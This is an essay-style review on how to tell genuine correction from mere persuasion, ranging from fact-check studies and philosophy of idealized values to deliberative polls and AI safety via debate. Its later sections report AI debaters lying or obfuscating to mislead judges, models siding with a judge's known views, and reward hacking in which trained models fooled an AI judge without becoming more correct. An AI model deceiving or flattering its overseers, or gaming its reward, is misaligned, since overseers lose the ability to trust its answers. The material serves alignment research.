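In an experiment reported in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, some participants read a fact-check of a false claim they had not seen earlier in the experiment. In an immediate test, they rated their belief in the claim at 2.37 on average, compared with 4.29 for people who had seen neither the claim nor the fact-check. So the fact-check could lower belief even when readers had no earlier rating to defend.

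But an argument that misleads one person may mislead new judges in the same way, so a second group should read an equally skillful argument for the other side. If both arguments move their readers equally far from the answers people give when they see only the question, it means little that one of them convinced the treasurer.

A test with fresh judges can also miss a genuine correction. If the treasurer misread a column of figures, her colleague corrects her by pointing this out, but the same explanation won't change the judgment of someone who read the column properly.

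### Judging again after a delay

A person who changed her mind because she understood a reason should be able to reconstruct it later and reach the same judgment. If she only wanted to agree with the people around her, she may return to her first view once they are gone.

In *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (2014), according to TIME, researchers at Chinese universities asked men to rate the attractiveness of 280 women's faces and showed them the group's average rating after each one. The men rated the faces again after one day, three days, a week or three months. The group's opinion influenced their ratings for up to three days, but after that the men returned to their own judgments.

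However, real corrections also fade. The fact-check lowered belief in the false claim by 1.92 points in the immediate test. In the delayed test, participants who had read only the fact-check rated their belief at 3.99 on average, and the difference had shrunk to 0.30, too small to distinguish from chance.

Forgetting probably explains much of this. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, had people rate headlines, read corrections of the false ones, and then rate them all again immediately and after a week or a month. Belief in the false headlines fell after the corrections and then partly recovered. It stayed low for headlines that people still firmly recognised as corrected. Corrections lasted best when they gave both the false detail and the true one, which is a reason to name a mistake as well as supply the right answer.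 These fuller corrections also took longer to read, which may account for some of the benefit.

After seeing the right answer, people are more likely to correct errors they had been confident in, which psychologists call the hypercorrection effect. *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011) found that the effect was still there after a week, but some of the confident errors had come back.

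Persuasion can last whether or not it corrected anything. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a language model argued for political positions that the researchers had assigned to it. A month later, 36% to 42% of its immediate effect remained, a larger share than for the fact-check. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they give no reason to think that corrections last longer than other changes of mind.

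*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a small study of moral judgments, found that the effect of persuasion didn't fade over two weeks. On the researchers' index, the difference between a persuasive conversation and a neutral one was 0.107 immediately afterwards and 0.128 at the follow-up. With only about 50 participants, the increase may be due to chance, but the effect clearly had not disappeared. People can also keep a belief after the evidence for it is gone, as did the students who had read about invented firefighters.

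A delayed test is more useful if it covers more than the judgment. After two weeks, the colleague could ask the treasurer to explain the falling balance again without his help, or give her the transfer question. Researchers seldom wait that long. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that nearly all experiments measured people's opinions immediately after the persuasion. Tullis and Goldstone also leave open whether the errors students correct in peer instruction stay corrected.

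### Confidence after the discussion

People who have found their mistake often feel sure of their new answer, but many people who are still wrong feel sure too. On average, people who got the Linda puzzle wrong were 75% confident in their answer, and those who got it right were 85% confident. The most common rating among those who got it wrong was the highest on the scale, "As confident as the things I'm most confident about". The more confident half of this group were just as likely as the less confident half to change their minds after reading the argument for the right answer, so their confidence didn't show who would be hard to correct.

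Agreement also makes people more confident, even when they agree on something false. In Tullis and Goldstone's classes, confidence rose by about one point out of ten when partners had given the same answer. It rose only about a third of a point more when the answer was right than when it was wrong. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study of persuasion conducted in Hebrew, conversation made participants more certain of their positions whether or not their opinions changed.

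Confidence is some evidence of accuracy. In the psychology classes, the average correlation between the two rose slightly, from 0.40 before discussion to 0.48 after. Students who switched from wrong to right became more confident on average, while those who switched from right to wrong became less confident. If the treasurer feels less sure after changing her mind than before, she has a reason to look again. But a gain in confidence should not reassure her much when the adviser is a skilled persuader, since GPT-4.5 made people much more confident without making them more accurate.

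## Judgments of value, where no answer key exists

In September the treasurer will learn whether the summer lull explained the falling balance, but she will never learn in the same way how the club ought to spend its money. Suppose it has £2,000. She wants to repair the clubhouse roof, and a colleague wants to offer free places to children whose parents can't pay. After an hour's discussion she agrees with him. No bank statement will show whether he corrected her, and it isn't obvious what she could have been wrong about.

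### Errors that remain checkable

Much of her judgment rested on facts. She may have thought the roof was leaking when the water came from a blocked gutter, or not known that the council would match any money spent on children's places. If her colleague pointed out either fact, he corrected a mistake about how to get what she already wanted, and she can check both claims.

He could also have shown that her views were inconsistent, but that would have been less decisive. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a woman who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She will pay a little for each swap to a ticket she likes better, and after three swaps she has her original ticket and less money. She has to give up at least one of these preferences, but the inconsistency doesn't show which.

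Suppose the colleague took the treasurer to watch the children train, and she came away caring more about them. She may always have cared about children like these but failed to picture them. Or she may now care about something new, in which case her old judgment is out of date, like Monday's balance after the club paid its bill on Tuesday. Someone who believes in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks can say the old judgment was false. Other philosophers have tried to explain, without relying on such facts, how a person can be mistaken about value.

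### What a fully informed person would want

One popular answer is that the better judgment is the one a person would reach with full information and careful reflection. Richard Brandt developed a version of this for desires in 1979. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person undergoing what Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process, and as irrational if it would not.

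Brandt excluded the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because he was trying to let only facts and logic persuade people. But a desire can survive the procedure merely because it is hard to change. Sennett objects that the cravings of an alcoholic who knows exactly how drinking has harmed him would count as rational. Brandt accepted that no amount of information would change some desires learned early in life, and that these desires would therefore count as rational.

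Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives an account of what is good for a person, as distinct from what is morally right. It can be set out in four steps:

1. People often want things out of ignorance or confusion, so wanting something doesn't make it good for them.
2. Imagine a version of the person who has complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination, and no faults in her reasoning about means to ends.
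3. Ask what this idealized person would want her actual self to want, if she were to find herself in her actual self's situation.
4. Whatever would satisfy that want is good for the actual person.

In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. If a doctor explains this and he puts down the milk, he has corrected his preference much as he would correct a factual belief.

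The third step uses the idealized self's advice because the idealized and actual selves need different things. Someone who wants to see a film needs cinema listings, for example, but a fully informed version of that person would already know what is showing. Railton also holds that the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the fluids good for him, and that his idealized self only recognizes this.

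David Enoch raised a problem in 2005 for those who think idealized desires themselves create value. If a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear why we should improve them first. Replacing a watch's flat battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Sobel replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that a person needs information to know what she is choosing between. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best should cleanse her palate between flavours, even though only her own liking makes a flavour the best for her. This seems a good answer as long as she doesn't change as she tastes them.

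### Lives that no one standpoint can take in

Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, contrasts choosing an ice cream flavour with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Trying a flavour doesn't change a person's tastes, but each of these lives requires her to develop some sensibilities and stifle others. Rosati argues that anyone who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this shows that such a person is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

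Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. According to a LessWrong post co-written by the user crazy88, his reasoning is that some lives can't be evaluated without living them, and living one can make a person unable to experience another without bias. If she tries the lives in turn, each will affect how she experiences the next. She could take a drug that made her forget each life after living it, then recover all the memories at the end. But she would then judge every life as someone who remembers all of them, which is not how she experienced any of them, and the process might drive her mad. Sobel also worries that, once fully informed, she might see her actual self's life the way people see life after a severe brain injury, and decide that her actual self would be better off dead.

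Even if an idealized self could take in every life from one standpoint, it might be too different from the actual person to speak for her. Rosati imagines someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To know how much this hurts them, her idealized self would need empathy that she herself lacks. Norlin compares her to a person who hates chocolate and has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of him is obsessed with it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an idealized self who undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. He would like his actual self to convert too, but the actual self could reasonably refuse.

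Sobel imagines that he has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it, so pineapple would already be good for him. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) describes David, who would be a music fan if he were fully informed but may currently feel nothing when he hears music. Zhuang finds it counterintuitive that a concert David wouldn't enjoy is good for him. The two cases help show where the trouble starts, because Sobel only has to taste pineapple to enjoy it, while David would have to become a different person to enjoy the concert.

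Railton saw part of the difficulty. In a footnote he compares it to a problem of measurement, since giving people the information they need to discover their interests may disturb the psychology we hoped to observe. He doesn't think this justifies scepticism, because even asking people what they prefer can change their preferences.

These objections matter most for large choices and large idealizations. Learning that he is dehydrated hardly makes Lonnie a different person. Norlin suggests that Rosati's arguments leave room for a more modest account, based on everything a person is capable of knowing instead of everything there is to know. The LessWrong post distinguishes between defining what is good for someone and finding out about it. A definition has to work in every case, but a rough method of finding out can still be useful. One could ask whether the treasurer would still favour the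 children's places if she also knew about the gutter and the council's offer, and answer that without imagining her living every possible life.

### Reflective equilibrium

Full information isn't enough to settle what a person should do when her own values conflict. John Rawls's answer was reflective equilibrium, which extends Nelson Goodman's idea about rules of inference to ethics. A person starts with judgments about particular cases and general principles that seem to explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she has less reason to keep, and continues until her principles and judgments fit together.

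Suppose someone believes that one population is better off than another if its average wellbeing is higher. A critic asks her to imagine ten people in agony, each with a wellbeing of −10, where anything below zero is worse than not existing. If ten more people come into existence at −8, the average rises to −9, so her principle implies that adding ten miserable lives has made things better.

She may have thought that adding miserable lives could never be an improvement. The critic has now argued, from a principle she accepts, that it can. But if adding these lives is plainly no improvement, her principle is false. Giving up the principle would be at least as reasonable as giving up the judgment, and most people would probably give up the principle.

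She might decide to count total wellbeing instead, which correctly ranks the larger group lower, at −180 against −100. But then 2,000 people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each, count as better than ten people at 100 each, since the totals are 2,000 and 1,000. She has to weigh this uncomfortable result too, and she may keep neither principle.

When someone abandons a moral judgment because of an argument she can't answer, we can't yet call the change a correction. The argument shows only that she can't accept all of its premises and reject its conclusion. To show that her judgment was the mistake, the person making the argument also has to show that the premises deserve more confidence than the judgment does. Someone who drops a firm judgment for a principle she first heard ten minutes ago may have given up the belief that deserved more confidence.

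Rawls also gave no formula for weighing a simple principle against a strong intuition. In science, people can justify a preference for simple theories by its record of true predictions, but Carlsmith asks why that preference should carry over to values if there is no independent truth about them. Two people who use Rawls's method may start with the same beliefs, weigh simplicity differently, and reach different but stable sets of views.

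### When the order of arguments decides

One person might reach either of two such endpoints, depending on what he hears first. Carlsmith describes a man called Giovanni who holds three inconsistent beliefs. He thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He thinks it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. And he thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

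Suppose, to make the example precise, that Giovanni holds the first belief with a firmness of 9 on some scale and the other two with a firmness of 6 each. When he has to choose, he gives up the weaker. Two arguments might sway him:

- **The button.** If pressing a button would save a child on another continent but ruin his suit, he ought to press it. This adds 2 to his belief that there is no difference between the cases.
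- **The demands.** If it is wrong to buy the suit, it is wrong to buy almost any luxury, and he will have to give most of his money away. This adds 2 to his belief that buying the suit is permissible.

He hears the arguments a year apart. During that year he lives by whichever belief he kept, and this makes the belief firmer by 1, because people tend to become attached to what they do.

| | Hears the button argument first | Hears the demands argument first |
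|---|---|---|
| After the first argument | No difference 8, buying permissible 6 | No difference 6, buying permissible 8 |
| What he does for a year | Gives the money away | Buys suits |
| After that year | No difference 9, buying permissible 6 | No difference 6, buying permissible 9 |
| After the second argument | No difference 9, buying permissible 8 | No difference 8, buying permissible 9 |
| Where he ends up | Goes on giving | Goes on buying suits |

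Both Giovannis have heard the same two arguments, neither believes anything false about the world, and each has removed the inconsistency. If either looks back, he will think he has learned something the other missed. If Giovanni had heard both arguments on the same day, both beliefs would have stood at 8, and he would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

The year of habit may deserve to count, because people also come to love their families and home towns by living with them, and few would want to discard those attachments as errors. Even if we leave the habit out, the second argument brings the two beliefs level at 8, so he still has no reason to go back.

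Railton's account faces the same problem. To argue that there is a definite answer to what a fully informed person would want, he suggests building up to full information in small steps, since we often know how one new fact would change someone's desires. He admits that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, and calls that "a big 'if'".

### Several legitimate endpoints

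Carlsmith thinks the order might well matter even for an ideally informed person, and that there may be no privileged way to choose among the results. He considers three ways of picking the right procedure for reflection.

Perhaps one procedure for judging value is best no matter who uses it. The most plausible candidate is judging with full information, but a person who knew everything would still have to decide what to do about conflicting desires. If facts about the world can't settle what she should value now, more facts won't either. Adding a requirement such as empathy or a cool head seems to bring in other values, such as a preference for calm judgments over heated ones.

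Letting each person use the procedure she already endorses may not settle the matter, because people can be as divided about how to reflect as they are about anything else. Giovanni, for example, may have no settled view about whether a year of habit should count. And someone who trusts a procedure may sensibly stop trusting it when she learns that it would make her give up something she cherishes.

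Finally, she could use the procedure that she would endorse after reflecting well. This is circular unless someone has already said what reflecting well involves. Her approval of the procedure after using it isn't enough, because successful brainwashing would also produce approval. Both Giovannis approve of how they came to think as they do, and a new doctoral student at William James University might too.

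Carlsmith gives the example of an altruist who learns that reading a novel would turn him into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. He regards it as a kind of brainwashing now, but would regard it as a revelation after reading it. He can predict his change of mind perfectly and still not know whether to read the book. If the question were factual, he could ask how often such changes lead people to the truth, but here there may be no truth to reach. The switching formula can't be applied when first answers are neither right nor wrong.

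It still seems useful to ask whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could have talked the altruist into anything, the altruist has reason to distrust the result. But Carlsmith notes that children who grew up in a different home town would have become attached to that one instead, and that a message can be a kind of mind-hacking and still depend on its particular content.

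Some endpoints may still be better than others. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so it would be a mistake for him to do so, however much those selves disagreed about the rest. Both Giovannis still believe that it is wrong to let the drowning child die. If nearly all careful routes lead to the same view, a person who reaches it by one of them has some reason to think that her earlier view was mistaken. If the routes lead to different views, Carlsmith argues that she has to choose, and that what she would have thought under other conditions is advice she may accept or reject. One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self.

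Realists will find Carlsmith's view unsatisfying, since it allows that someone may reflect without error and arrive at values that others find monstrous. The view also makes it harder for a person to say what is at stake when she chooses between endpoints of reflection, if neither choice could be a mistake. Carlsmith says he has no worked-out account of how such a choice avoids being arbitrary.

### Deliberative polls

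Political scientists have tried to bring ordinary people closer to the conditions that philosophers imagine. James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. Researchers survey a random sample of the public on an issue and invite them to spend a weekend together. Participants receive briefing materials that advisers from different sides have checked for balance. They talk in small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts and politicians, but they aren't asked to reach agreement. At the end, they answer the original survey again.

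Views often change a lot. At the first such poll, held in Manchester in 1994, the share of about 300 participants who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. In eight polls for electricity companies in Texas later that decade, the average share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. At America in One Room, which brought more than 500 voters to Texas in 2019, the share of Republicans who wanted to require undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%.

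The weekend itself isn't responsible for all such changes, because people who know they are going may start reading and talking beforehand. Fishkin and several colleagues separated these effects at a poll in New Haven by randomly varying which of two topics participants discussed first, and asking for their views between the two discussions. The discussions changed opinions a lot on how towns should share tax revenue, which few people had thought about, but only slightly on a much-debated airport expansion. People may have had less left to learn about the airport, or they may have been more attached to their opinions.

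Fishkin considers the new opinions better. Participants usually answer more factual questions correctly afterwards, and he and his colleagues argue that this learning drives much of the change. If so, some of the change is ordinary correction. Someone who thought prison was cheap until they learned what it costs was making a checkable error. But a participant can learn the cost of prison and also come to care less about punishment, and the second survey measures only the combined effect.

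Critics doubt that the setting is neutral. In *Against Deliberation*, the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that discussion favours people who are used to being listened to and whose way of speaking others consider reasonable. The organizers also choose the experts and approve the briefing, and another equally accurate briefing might lead people to different judgments.

An experiment in Colorado shows how much the setup of a discussion can affect where people end up. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups drawn from their own city. The liberals generally became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in the opinions they gave privately afterwards. At America in One Room, by contrast, Democrats and Republicans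 moved closer together on many issues. Fishkin can reply that the Colorado groups lacked balanced materials, moderators and opponents, and that people who hear both sides are better placed to judge. That is a good reason to trust his procedure over the Colorado one on questions of fact. But when the question is one of value, preferring his procedure is itself a judgment about how people ought to reflect, although many people on both sides would accept it before they knew where it would lead them.

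## Debate as a way to correct a judge

People at one of Fishkin's polls hear from competing experts, so if one expert leaves something out, another can mention it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using AI systems in a similar way for questions so hard that a person can neither answer them nor reliably check an AI's answer. A second AI of equal ability could look for flaws in the answer and point them out to the person, who would then only have to judge the argument between the two AIs.

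### The game and its premise

The simplest version of a debate has five steps:

1. Two AI agents see the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most useful true things.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and over many games each agent learns to win as often as it can.

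In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back. The judge may have felt sure each time, so her certainty is a poor reason to end the debate. It ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and gives up.

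The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, and both agents should learn that honesty is the best way to win. Developers could then ask a trained agent for its opening answer and skip the debate. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

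They also give an example in which a lie is easy to expose. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 1,000. The answer is 168, but Alice says 169. The judge can't count them all, so Bob asks Alice how many of her primes are up to 500 and how many are above it. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers must be false. Bob picks a false count and asks her to split it the same way. After about ten splits, Alice is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime, and the judge can check it.

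Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, to describe what debate could achieve in principle. Let H be a judge who can carry out only quick checks. A single adviser can help H with question q if there is some statement x that lets H verify the answer:

∃x H(q, x)

With an opponent, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that there is a statement x that H accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns, perfect debaters could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This is only an analogy for debates with human judges, since people don't apply the same reliable check every time.

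The judge must also have something to check. Irving and colleagues note that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues soon asked whether the premise holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey proposed rating a form of debate by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer.

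### What an opponent should change

In the switching formula, adding an opponent should mainly lower s_r, the share of right answers that people give up. A lone adviser who attacks right answers will talk some people out of them, and an opponent can defend those answers. People who start out wrong will also hear their answer defended, but if they can see what is wrong with the defence, the share of wrong answers that people give up, s_w, should stay high.

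The table uses invented rates to show how this could work, and how it could fail, when half of the judges start out right. The lone adviser argues against each judge's first answer.

| | Wrong answers given up | Right answers given up | Chance that a switcher had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone adviser | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Opponent added, and judges follow the refutations | 60% | 20% | 75% |
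| Opponent added, but judges can't tell good replies from bad | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Opponent added, but judges share the false side's bias | 30% | 40% | 43% |

If judges can't tell good replies from bad, the debaters weaken each other's cases equally. Judges then switch less often, but a switch is no stronger evidence that they were wrong before. Judges could have this trouble because the subject is too technical, or because one debater makes it too technical. A dishonest debater can spread a false argument over so many steps that the opponent knows one of them is wrong but can't find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, presents a form of debate meant to prevent it.

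A shared bias is worse, because debate can then make a judge's switch less informative than it was with a single adviser. In the card question, a judge may already feel that a rule about blue calls for turning over the blue card. A debater defending the wrong answer only has to agree with her, while the honest debater has to explain why her intuition is wrong.

### An experiment that recorded first answers

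In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people in five experiments. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, rated their confidence, and answered again afterwards.

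Some participants read a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had to defend one statement in three short turns. Others took part in a consultancy, in which a single copy argued for one statement, true or false, and the participant could question it. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = .028). It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, but that change could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose by about 10 points out of 100 after debate and by 16 after consultancy, even though consultancy did not improve accuracy.

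Participants in two further experiments also read a debate and answered again before a group discussion. The table shows how many people changed their answers after reading the debate, calculated from the reported percentages.

| | Wrong answers given up | Right answers given up | Chance that a switcher had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 47% |
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 83% |
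| Debate, before discussion with other people | 21 of 61 (34%) | 7 of 66 (11%) | 75% |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 18 of 52 (35%) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 56% |

People were much more likely to keep a right answer when somebody was defending it, but debate did not make them more likely to give up a wrong one. They changed about 35% of their wrong answers in each of the three debate groups, slightly fewer than after consultancy. A switch after a debate was therefore better evidence of an earlier error, although how much better varied a lot between groups that had done much the same thing. The gain in accuracy was 16 points in the main debate experiment, but 11 and 4 points in the other two, and neither of those smaller gains was statistically significant.

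The main debate group began below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen somewhat even if people had just guessed again. But people who guess again give up right answers as readily as wrong ones, and these participants gave up wrong answers more readily. Besides having no opponent, consultancy differed from debate because participants could question the consultant but could only read the debate.

Among people who began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% after debate. That is a large gain, but most of them still ended up with the wrong answer.

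Carro and colleagues also tried a kind of transfer question, in which some participants read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. Someone who had read about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s might have to judge whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had taught her that supersonic airliners existed, she could work out the answer.

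Accuracy was 50.6% on the first claims and 58.4% on the related ones. The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carried over, because this group's final accuracy was almost the same as that of people who judged the claim they had read about. But 58.4% was not reliably better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correcting for the number of tests), and the true difference between the two groups could be 13 to 15 points in either direction. So the experiment doesn't establish that people learned something they could use on a new question.

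### Hidden stories and shared knowledge

The first encouraging results came from debates in which the debaters had information the judge lacked. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, Julian Michael describes debates over short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not, but they could show her passages guaranteed to be genuine, which she could rely on even if she couldn't trust what the debaters said about them. Michael's team compared this with consultancy, where the consultant had an even chance of defending the wrong answer, and found that judges were more accurate after debates.

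Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same kind of task with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debate again helped judges who couldn't see the story, and it helped more when the researchers selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness. The premise predicts this, since extra skill should be more useful to the side with the truth. Human judges were more accurate than AI judges in every format the researchers tried.

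Without a hidden text, the results are less consistent. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton found that in such cases debate was often no better than letting the judge answer directly. It could make the judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or equally capable. Debate did better than consultancy, but this is a weak comparison because a consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. A judge might do better with debate than with consultancy and still gain nothing from hearing arguments.

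How much debate helps seems to depend on the judge's ability, which can be too low or too high. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested AI judges on code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. A judge who can't understand an objection gains nothing from it. Debaters who are no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones have little to teach her.

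Judges also bring their own opinions. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues studied this with claims about COVID-19 and climate change, using human judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Carro and colleagues report that debate led to smaller gains in that study than in their own, although Carro's participants also started out less accurate and had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues had chosen unfamiliar topics partly because people's existing beliefs about them would be weaker. Their results may therefore be a poor guide to how well debate works on questions where people have already taken sides.

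### AI models as judges

Developers would need a vast number of judgments to train AI systems by debate. People are slow and expensive, so AI models would probably do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges, all older or weaker than the best now available.

GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the models could already answer many of the questions correctly before the debates, so they had less room to improve than the human participants.

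The order of the arguments also affected the small models' judgments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when the same arguments were presented in the reverse order. An honest debater can't refute a preference for whoever speaks first. Researchers can show each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, which stops the preference from favouring one side overall but doesn't make the judge any better at assessing arguments.

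To study models that start out wrong, the researchers instructed some of them to hold a false belief about the general topic. With these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%, even though GPT-5.2 had improved without them. The instructions may have been unclear, because the models were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons.

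### Panels of judges

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three will then be right 65% of the time, and a majority of seven 71%. If all the judges make the same mistakes, the majority will be right 60% of the time however many there are. If their mistakes are independent but a debater has found an argument that misleads most people, so that each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three will be right 35% of the time.

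In theoretical work from 2026, which Carro and colleagues summarize, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues showed that a dishonest debater may be able to win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. A jury might reduce this danger if its members have different weaknesses, but adding jurors who share the same weakness would not.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by reanalysing answers they had already collected. They sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out what each group would have decided. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest figure for human judges in the study. But the weighted vote got only two more groups right than the simple majority, and the people in these groups had never voted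 together.

Weighting by confidence makes sense only if confident judges are more often right. People who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. But Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was less confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so confidence weighting would favour its errors.

Discussion helped less than voting. When people talked in small groups after the debate, their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1.

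AI judges on panels tended strongly to conform. Carro and colleagues gave a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a mixture of true and false beliefs. During discussion, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and the panel's accuracy fell.

Minority judges with a true general belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with a false one adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that false positions may sometimes be more persuasive, which would count against the premise of debate. However, the gap was not statistically significant, and it reversed on panels that combined different models with different assigned personalities. On those panels, when there were seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from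 58.3% to 64.3%. The study can't show whether the different models or the different personalities were responsible.

### What the debaters believe

In experiments like these, the researchers usually decide which debater defends the false answer. But a debater that believes the false answer can defend it without lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to separate lying from defending a false answer by using 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked four models for their views several times, in different words, and kept only the questions on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated each other, with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

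All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This partly supports the premise, but as with the models in Jones and colleagues' experiments, the advantage may come from sincerity rather than truth. The experiment couldn't separate the two because its questions had no right answers. When another model compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it rated the arguments that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The researchers don't know why arguments that seemed better won less often.

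Debaters may also tell judges what they want to hear. When the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with a model, and let the model choose which side to argue, it often chose the judge's side over its own. In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. If both choose the answer that suits the judge's bias, neither argues for the other answer.

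### Training with debate

Irving and colleagues wanted to use debate to train AI systems, but most experiments have only asked existing models to debate. Training is a harder test, because the debaters get many chances to learn what persuades the judge.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained language models using an AI judge's verdicts on their solutions to school mathematics problems. The judge had no answer key. The share of solutions it passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means learning to exploit errors in the source of the reward instead of getting better at the task.

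Debate might prevent this by giving another agent a reason to expose bad solutions. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported an early success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which they trained debaters on questions about stories. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) then tested whether a critic can protect a weaker judge over a long period of training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the debate version, one copy of the model wrote a solution and another criticized it, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

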